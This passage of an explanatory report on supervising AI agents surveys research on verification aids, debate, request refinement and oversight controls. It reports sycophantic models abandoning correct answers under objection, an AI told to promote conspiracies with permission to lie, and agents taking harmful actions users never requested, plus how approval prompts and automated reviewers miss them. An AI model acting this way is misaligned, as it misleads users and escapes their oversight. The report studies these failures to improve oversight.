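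Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, examined this choice in more detail. Their team at Google DeepMind built an assistant that checks a sentence written by Google's Gemini in five steps:

1. It divides the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the pages it finds.
4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim.
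5. It rates each claim and then the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, took the most common rating as its verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. Across 1,918 sentences, the verdict was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and people did better.

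Jain and colleagues then tested nine versions of the assistant's output on sentences where it was unsure. Only one version, which showed the search results and selected quotations, significantly improved people's overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, this version raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw this version did about as well as people with no help (64.0 and 61.5 percent).

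People who also saw the reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. The quotations may still have helped in those cases because the assistant had found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The researchers also tried accepting the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise taking a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence. This combination was right 91.3 percent of the time, clearly more accurate than either people or the assistant alone on a realistic task. On the sentences where the assistant was uncertain, the majority was right 84.5 percent of the time and the average individual 75.1 percent. An ordinary user has no group to vote, but these figures imply that with one person in its place, overall accuracy would be about 90 percent, still better than the assistant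 alone.

How much the evidence contributed to the 91.3 percent is less certain. The same combination with unaided raters scored 89.3 percent, but that was in an earlier round, and the raters improved with practice. In a later round, the unaided combination reached 90.3 percent and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing practiced raters the full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. Such evidence may therefore be most useful to people new to a task.

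### Tests on a wider range of tasks

*Human-AI Complementarity* covered one kind of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and Shi and colleagues' experiment covered many, including general knowledge, reasoning and detecting deception. For help, people in the former got the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while people in Shi and colleagues' experiment got three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason.

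| Experiment and type of help | People alone | AI alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues: explanation and verdict | 59% | 78% | 74% |
| Jain and colleagues: search results and quotations, uncertain cases only | 69.3% | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*: two answers, uncertain cases only | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues: three answers, majority of three people | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |

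People with help clearly outperformed both people alone and the AI alone only when they saw evidence without a verdict. With two candidate answers, they beat GPT-5-mini by less than one question out of 122.

In Shi and colleagues' study, the effects on accuracy were larger than the averages suggest. Seeing the three answers lowered people's accuracy from 36.7 to 20.6 percent on questions that Sonnet got wrong, and raised it by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet got right. In another version, Gemini broke each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. People's accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. People are most useful when they catch what the model misses, but in both versions the help made their errors more like the model's.

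Some questions were about whether an agent's plan was safe. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent without help to 81.2 percent with the three answers and 84.9 percent with the subtasks. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't show that the help caused these changes. For about two-fifths of all the questions, the model in the "AI alone" comparison could search the web, but the helper could not. Even so, the drop in accuracy on unsafe plans matches the overreliance in the fact-checking experiments.

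People could still add a lot, since they were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of the questions. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 78 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human-model pairings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. A similar attempt with GPT-5-mini gained 0.4 points over the model alone.

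Jain and colleagues' combination probably did better because their assistant's confidence predicted its errors well. GPT-5-mini's confidence on the deception tasks was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Help can also be misdirected. When GPT-5-mini divided the deception tasks into subtasks, people's accuracy didn't improve. In one type of task, people had to decide whether an AI was acting suspiciously in a conversation, but the subtasks covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of them dealt with deception.

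### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. This is meant to work because a false claim is harder to defend when an opponent has an incentive to expose it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories that the models could read but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, both models wrote an argument at the same time, having seen the arguments from earlier rounds. A tool marked quotations that matched the story, and the judge then chose an answer.

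Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater. They were right 78 percent with a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, and 60 percent with no help. Khan and colleagues also selected more persuasive arguments and tested them on AI judges. These arguments made the judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser.

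This setup favors debate because the judges couldn't look anything up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate has not consistently beaten answering directly when the debaters have no information the judge doesn't have. An agent's user can usually open the web page or file. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, where people could research claims online, two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, and people may have ignored them.

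In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims that people already had opinions about. They asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4 percent before, 60.0 percent after). When an adviser disputed a correct answer, people kept that answer only 49.3 percent of the time. A false critique could also lead people to abandon correct answers.

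But a single adviser that is wrong half the time is worse than most helpers people would choose. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people ended up right 84 percent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 percent when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, it would help them more than the debate did if it was right more than about 70 percent of the time. Debate is therefore most attractive when users have little reason to trust any single helper. It also takes effort, at about 11 minutes per claim.

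Carro and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure scientific topics. People chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser again made no significant difference. Guessing would be right half the time, so debate moved people from below chance to slightly above it. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for everyone. Confidence was a more useful signal here than in the programming experiments.

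Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI did not work reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Users may also trust a persuasive but misleading helper. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and it could substantially shift belief either way. People rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it. These models had instructions to persuade and permission to lie, so the result doesn't show how ordinary helpers usually behave. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, which supports giving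 people an opposing argument.

### Flagging suspect steps

Most of these methods judge a finished answer, but the user of an agent may also need to know which step went wrong. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) describes a verifier for this. One model divides a task into steps, and other models carry them out. People define what each kind of step should produce and label examples as passes or failures. The verifier learns from these labels, using 26 features that include another model's ratings against the human criteria, measures of uncertainty and the step's position in the plan. It flags steps that probably failed, and a combined score ranks whole tasks by how likely they are to be wrong.

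In one example, a farmer has 16 eggs and eats three for breakfast. The model that does the first subtraction outputs five instead of 13, and the later steps then fail too. Flagging that subtraction would take the user straight to the original mistake and save much of the diagnosis time in Zhou and colleagues' scheduling model.

When GPT-4o carried out the steps, the verifier judged them correctly about 88 percent of the time on four sets of math problems. This figure may be too high, because in the largest set the researchers kept only the 973 steps, out of 1,975, on which all three human labelers agreed, and those were probably the clearest cases. We also can't tell from accuracy alone how many good steps the verifier would flag. Sung and colleagues had not yet tested the verifier with users, so their results show only that it can be accurate on its own.

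## What happens when a request is refined: experiments and simulations

Once people spot a problem in a result, a refined request can fix it in six ways, shown here with the Seattle Aquarium task. The family asked how much annual passes would save over four visits, and the agent's total relies on non-resident prices and a guessed youth ticket price.

| Refinement | What the user might write |
|---|---|
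| Add a missing constraint | "We only go on weekends." |
| Correct a wrong assumption | "We live in Seattle, so use the resident prices." |
| Narrow or widen the scope | "Just compare the adult prices," or "Do the zoo as well." |
| Ask for evidence | "Open the page that lists the youth price and quote it." |
| Repeat unchanged | The same question again, or "Try again." |
| Restart with everything in one message | A new conversation that opens with the ages, the home city, the weekend visits and the question |

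Each experiment tested only one or two of these. Most used chat models without a browser or other tools, so their results apply less directly to agents.

### Requests that arrive in parts

Language models do worse when they receive a request in parts than when they receive it all at once. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, compared the two on 627 tasks. On a scale of 0 to 100, splitting the request lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete requests, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost the fewest points.

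The design comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, who took complete instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, software commands, arithmetic, table captions and document summaries. One arithmetic problem asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. They turned each instruction into a conversation as follows:

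1. GPT-4o split the instruction into parts, and the researchers checked and edited them.
2. The first message gave only the general aim, such as finding out when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight.
3. A simulated user, run by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one more part in each message.
4. An automatic evaluator scored every full answer the tested model offered. The conversation ended when an answer was right or no parts remained.

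A model that works out an answer before it learns about the melting will get three hours, but the right answer is five.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 percent lower when instructions were split over several messages. Scores stayed at about 95 percent of their original level when the same parts were listed in a single message, so rewording the instruction did little harm. Much newer models have since replaced those tested, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on later models and found a drop of 33 percent. Some of those models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks.

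#### Ability and reliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become less able to do a task, or that it does the task less consistently. To separate these, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and calculated

ability = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model's summaries score between 70 and 80 when the model gets the whole request at once, and between 25 and 75 when it gets the request in parts. Its near-best work is only slightly worse, but the gap between its near-best and near-worst work grows from about 10 points to about 50.

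The real results followed this pattern. Splitting the instruction lowered the models' ability by an average of 16 percent and raised their unreliability by 112 percent. They could often still do the task but did it much less consistently, so one failed refinement is weak evidence that a model can't do what the user wants.

Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on that answer when given new facts. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Minimizing randomness in the models' output didn't solve it.

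On translation, however, the same two models did about as well when each new message added two sentences as when they received the whole document at once. Adding sentences doesn't change the earlier translations, whereas learning about the melting changes the whole answer. Widening the scope of a request may therefore be safer than adding a constraint, as long as the new work doesn't affect the old.

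Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could bias the results in either direction. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes them as "lazy" because they don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. Someone who writes "we live in Seattle, so use the resident prices" helps the model more than someone who only mentions Seattle. But the simulated users always supplied every necessary fact eventually, which real users may not do. The experiments are therefore better evidence about adding missing constraints than about correcting wrong assumptions.

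### Restating and restarting

Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the request would help. This table gives average scores on four of the six tasks.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| As a list of parts, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| In parts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In parts, then restated in full at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
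| In parts, with every earlier part repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Restating everything at the end of the conversation recovered about half the loss. Listing all the parts in a single message avoided more than nine-tenths of it. A user who restarts is in effect doing the latter, because the model has no earlier conversation to work from.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause some of the damage. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks graded as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. However, a comparison on 40 Qwen3-14B conversations showed a benefit beyond that variation.

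The effect of removing the replies depended heavily on the task. Scores rose by 22 points on software commands but fell by 13 points on coding, perhaps because earlier code contains useful work. This is a reason to keep the good parts of a coding agent's work when starting a new conversation.

Deleting only the harmful reply would be better still, but users have little way of knowing which reply that is. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 64 percent of the conversations at least one replacement helped. Whether a replacement helped was almost unrelated to how close the reply was to the end of the conversation.

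Laban and colleagues advise users to put all their requirements into one message before trying again. They suggest asking the model to list everything the user has told it, then pasting that list into a new conversation. The user should read the list before pasting it, because the model may include one of its own assumptions. If the list puts the family outside Washington State, the new conversation will start with the same mistake.

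### Errors that survive a new conversation

Starting a new chat helps when the conversation caused the error, but does little if the model would get the question wrong anyway. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested small open models on short factual questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave 81 wrong answers that it didn't correct when Tran asked again. Repeating the question further fixed two of the 81, and asking it in a new chat fixed none.

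Supplying the correct answer fixed 75 to 95 percent of these errors, depending on the wording. A user who knows the answer has less need of the model, but Tran also tried giving the model one sentence from a document search. By Tran's main scoring method, this fixed 67 to 76 percent of the errors when the sentence contained the answer and at most 12 percent when it didn't.

Tran selected errors that had already recurred once when the request was repeated, so the results don't show how often a second attempt works in general. An agent with web access may also find a better page the second time. But if a new conversation produces the same doubtful youth price, the family should give the agent the page that lists the price rather than ask a third time.

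### Automatic prompt rewriting

Software can also reword a request for the user. *Intent Mismatch* reports that rewriting users' messages recovered much of the performance that models lose when users give a request in parts.

Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, tested prompt rewriting on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They looked for messages in which users showed dissatisfaction, then found the prompts that had led to the disappointing answers. They used a language model to assess, from the conversation up to that point, whether each prompt needed changing. If it did, the model rewrote it while trying to preserve the user's intent, and listed its improvements, such as clarity or specificity, and its assumptions. A chatbot then answered the new prompt.

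GPT-4o compared the original and new versions on a five-point scale. When GPT-4o had also written the new prompt and answer, it rated the new version higher in 80 percent of cases and the original higher in 19 percent. The new version won most often on technology questions (87 percent) and least often on writing tasks (73 percent). Rewriting also worked better later in a conversation, when there was more evidence of what the user wanted. When GPT-4o-mini did both the writing and the judging, the new version won 81 percent of the time in conversations of five turns or more and 68 percent in shorter ones.

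Better prompts explain only part of this improvement, and much of it can come from the model that answers. The original answers came from the chatbot in the log, while the new ones often came from a different model. When the small model Ministral-3B both rewrote the prompts and answered them, the new versions won 43 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent when GPT-4o answered Ministral's rewritten prompts. Isolating the effect of rewriting would require the same chatbot to answer both versions of the prompt.

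The judging method also can't fully detect a wrong guess about what the user meant. GPT-4o saw the rewritten prompt along with the answer to it, and the original users weren't there to correct the guess. For example, one user wrote only "Ruleta Casino". If they wanted a program that simulates a roulette wheel and the rewriter asked for the rules of roulette, the chatbot could give an excellent answer to the wrong question. Sarkar and colleagues found the rewriters' assumptions plausible, but they could still be wrong. A product that rewrites prompts could reduce this risk by showing users its assumptions before using them.

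### Objecting to a correct answer

Users also object to correct answers, and models often change those answers in response. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 math and reasoning questions, then replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Newer models have since replaced most or all of the four.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers fixed |
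|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its right answers after a question but abandoned 71 percent of them after a flat contradiction. GPT-5.2 lost more right answers after the question. Neither objection was safe to use with every model, and neither led any model to correct more than 18 wrong answers.

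Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested whether eleven models, most of them newer, changed their answers on 240 short moral judgments when a user objected. A model may change its answer just because it has to answer twice, so they ran each conversation without the objection as well and measured the difference. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often when the user mildly asserted the opposite view, and 5 points more often when the user only expressed doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Neither kind of objection led Claude Opus 5 to change its answers.

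Models reversed their judgments after an objection far more often when their answers had varied from run to run. The effect was 37 to 40 points larger than on judgments where a model had always given the same answer. A reversal may therefore show that the model was undecided, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

This may help explain why GPT-5.2's results differed so much between the two studies. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in only 0.8 percent of its replies to objections. That study used questions of fact, explanation and advice on subjects such as health and law, and GPT-5.2 may have been more confident in its answers to these than in its answers to Saadat and Nemzer's reasoning problems.

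Alnasser and colleagues also found that a model's tone is a poor guide to whether it has changed its answer. Of the 32,340 replies they collected from 14 models, a third contained an apology, and 59 percent of those kept the original claim. A user who gets an apology still has to compare the new answer with the old one.

### What an objection should contain

Some models respond to an objection by redoing the work. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a change was an improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15 percent of replies without an objection, and in 70 to 91 percent after four of the six polite objections. Between 85 and 94 percent of those recalculated replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user asserted the opposite answer, it was more likely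 to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. If an answer changes after an objection, the user should look for new calculations or evidence that justify the change.

An objection can also include evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this on four small open models, using four question sets. When a model was wrong, they gave it a relevant passage or worked solution, and when it was right, they suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure.

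| Model | Wrong answers fixed by evidence | Same evidence after "I think" | Right answers lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 54% | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 56% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 40% | 17% |

Evidence worked better when presented as a reference note than as the user's own opinion, so users may do better to paste in a source than to paraphrase it. The last column shows the danger of suggesting an answer without supporting evidence. Tran likewise found that models adopted plausible wrong answers as well as correct ones. So if the user proposes a youth price and the agent agrees, the agreement does little to confirm the price.

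An objection with evidence tests an answer because the agent has to reconcile the evidence with what it said, while doubt alone gives it nothing new to compare the answer with. In the aquarium task, the family could paste in the price list or ask the agent to open it and quote the youth price. But the evidence has to settle the question. In Tran's experiments, models given a retrieved sentence that didn't contain the answer corrected few errors and abandoned up to 70 percent of their right answers.

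Training models to keep their answers can make them harder to correct. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep its right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the trained model abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 percentage points less often when given good evidence.

### Asking before answering

An agent can prevent some refinements by asking for missing facts before it starts. The models in Laban and colleagues' experiment could ask questions, and often did in early trials, but they also tended to answer too soon.

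*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports on training five models to hold back their answers until a request was complete. It concludes that such training can largely close the gap between requests that arrive in parts and those that arrive whole. However, its simulated users never changed their minds or took anything back. They also kept supplying the missing facts, which real users may not know to do. A family that doesn't know about resident prices won't think to mention where it lives, so the agent would have to ask.

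Questions take up the user's time, so the agent should ask only those that matter. For the aquarium, it should ask where the family lives and which days they will visit, because both affect the total. The agent has less reason to ask about details that would change the saving by a few cents.

Asking one question at a time may have another drawback, since it spreads the request over more messages. An agent could reduce this problem by asking all its questions together, then restating the complete request before it starts work. That would also let the user catch a wrong assumption early. The experiments with split requests didn't test this approach, but it follows from their finding that complete requests work best.

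### How agents turn a request into searches

Even a complete, carefully worded request may not reach the search engine in that form. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek had donated. The agents usually turned a request into a search in three steps:

1. The agent decided whether to search at all.
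2. It condensed the request and the earlier conversation into one or more short queries.
3. It read the results and often searched again with more specific queries.

Misdirection can occur at each step. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran searches for 825 of them and GPT-5.3-chat for only 140. A model that doesn't search has to answer from memory, which is risky when the question is about ticket prices.

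The second step leaves out a lot. Almost 80 percent of users' prompts had more than 20 words or other terms, while nearly all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. About 80 percent of the terms in the first queries came from the conversation history, compared with about 30 percent from the latest prompt (a term can appear in both). If the family had looked up hotels in Seattle earlier in the conversation, the agent might search for visitor prices. Starting a new conversation would remove that influence.

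In the third step, the agents added dates, places and names to their queries, and took more of their terms from earlier search results. This usually makes a search more precise, but it can make a mistake harder to undo. If the first results list non-resident prices, the agent may next search for a non-resident pass, and every later page will support the wrong assumption. Amani and colleagues measured how queries changed, but not how often the changes misrepresented what users wanted, so the size of this problem is unknown.

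The answer's citations may not reveal it. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims had support only in search results that the answer didn't cite. At least another 15 to 20 percent had no support in any page the agent found, and these were less accurate on average. If the trace lists the agent's queries, reading them is a quick way to check for it. The family could see what to correct from the word "non-resident" in a query, even if every price in the answer matched its source.

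## Where the user can step in: permission prompts, plans, interruptions and rewinding

Users usually refine a request after the agent delivers a result. Many agents also let them step in earlier, through four kinds of control.

| Control | What the user has to judge | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a single action (a permission prompt) | Is this action safe, and do I want it? | An understanding of what the action will do |
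| Reviewing a plan | Would these steps produce what I meant? | Knowledge of the task and of their own preferences |
| Interrupting a run | Is something going wrong? | Attention while the agent works |
| Going back to an earlier step | Where did it go wrong, and what should have happened there? | A diagnosis, and actions that can be undone |

A permission prompt covers much less than the checkpoints in Zhou and colleagues' scheduling model, where the user inspects all the work so far.

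### Magentic-UI's controls

Magentic-UI, the browser agent from the aquarium task, has the first three controls. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how they work:

1. If a request is unclear, the agent asks a question. It then drafts a plan in plain language, which the user can edit and must accept before work starts.
2. During the run, the user can pause the agent, send it a message, or take over its browser and then hand it back.
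3. Before each action, an "action guard" decides whether to ask for approval. The developers labeled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For cases in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides.

Mozannar and colleagues tried these controls with twelve people. The sessions seem to be the same ones in which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied the trace display, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. Participants often edited the plan before the run, mostly to add preferences. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while four specifically wanted to approve payments. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had asked for. Four wanted prompts to let them change the plan as well as answer yes or no.

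The team also tested how much a little help could improve the agent, using the language model GPT-4o both to run the agent and to play the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and reading files, the agent answered 30.3 percent correctly alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user who had background information on each question. The agent asked this user for help in only 10 percent of tasks. But few real users know as much about a task they hand over as the simulated user did. Its background information included a plan written by a person who had solved the question, and it supplied the final answer in the 18 percent of tasks where the agent gave none.

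### Approving one action at a time

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of prompts if 99 percent of the actions were harmless. To measure how well people review prompts, researchers have to plant dangerous ones and check whether people reject them.

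Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated reviewer that decides whether to allow the agent's actions.

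The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer stopped 89 percent. Anthropic's counts show how far their decisions overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the automated review had both checked every command, and either could stop it, together they would have caught 943 of the 1,053 (89.6 percent), barely more than the automated review alone.

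Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. But testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

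Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. Developers protecting their own files may be more careful, but the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The test measured only how often testers stopped bad commands (hits), not how often they refused harmless ones, so their overall skill at telling the two apart (*d′*) can't be calculated.

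Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users were working on their own projects and chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their tasks were. A language model graded the harm.

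Many users were already bypassing the permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For these users, automated review replaces little or no human review.

### How the automated reviewer decides

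Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens when the agent wants to act:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it would block the action, the model reasons through the case more carefully and makes a final decision.
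4. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring the user back in.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision to approve an action. This avoids a problem people have when reading traces, where a plausible explanation makes a wrong result seem right.

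In tests of an earlier version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the second look cut that to 0.4 percent but let a larger share of dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

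In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't mention. The user knows whether they meant that, but the reviewer has to infer it from the conversation. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to automated review is "arguably a regression".

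Automated review of actions also doesn't catch most of the errors in the aquarium task. An agent that guesses the youth ticket price doesn't delete files or send data anywhere, so a reviewer that looks for destructive or unauthorized actions wouldn't stop it, and the user still has to check the answer.

### Reviewing a plan

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which may well be true, but a plan also contains more to object to. If a plan involved 16 separate choices and users objected to each one 3 percent of the time, they would reject about 39 percent of plans even if they examined each choice no more closely than a permission prompt. A rejection, like other refinements, can also mean that the user has changed their mind.

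A better test is whether people reject bad plans and keep good ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people supervise an agent in six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the original plans were good and three had flaws.

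After seeing or editing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to lead to the right outcome. He and colleagues counted participants as right if they trusted a high-quality plan or distrusted a flawed one. Participants were right about half the time, whether or not they could edit the plan. Among those who couldn't edit, 79 to 97 percent trusted each flawed plan. The plans were neatly structured and covered most of the task, which may be why people trusted them.

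Editing improved some plans and made others worse. In one task, the agent had to make two currency exchanges, but its plan combined them in one step, and the system could carry out only one action per step. Nobody who had to use the original plan succeeded, while 10 to 13 percent of those who could edit it did, by splitting the step in two. On the three tasks whose original plans scored a perfect 5 out of 5, editing lowered the average to between 4.3 and 4.8. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed, but an agent may fail if a user deletes details it needs.

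Correcting the agent's actions during the run helped most when the error was visible then. In a task about booking a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was good, but it often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. About 23 percent of people who could step in during the run got the right result, compared with about 6 percent of those who couldn't. Across all six tasks, however, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the outcome, and both added to people's mental workload.

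These results may understate how useful plan review can be, because participants had not chosen the tasks and had to learn an unfamiliar plan format. A programmer reviewing a plan for their own software already knows what the software should do. Magentic-UI's users also edited plans for a different purpose, to say what they wanted. A plan that begins "find the non-resident ticket prices" would let the Seattle family correct the assumption before the agent acted on it. Plan review is therefore better suited to preventing misdirected answers than to catching silent errors, many of which happen only when the agent carries out the plan.

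### Plans that change during the work

Users can't foresee every choice that will come up. Several Magentic-UI participants tried to change the plan during the run, with mixed success. One complained that the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for scientific research that does not separate planning from execution. The plan appears inside the researcher's document as a list of steps, and the researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. If a plan starts with a literature search, the agent can run that step and show the papers it found. The researcher can then add a paper it missed, rerun the step, or rewrite the later steps in light of the results. The design comes from computational notebooks, in which data scientists run a program one block at a time and can go back to change a block.

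In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave people more control over the agent than a chat interface did, and was about as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly between themselves and the agent. These findings don't show that people caught more errors. However, users of Magentic-UI have to notice a problem before they know to press its pause button, and Cocoa's design addresses this weakness by showing researchers intermediate results as a normal part of the work.

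### Interrupting a run

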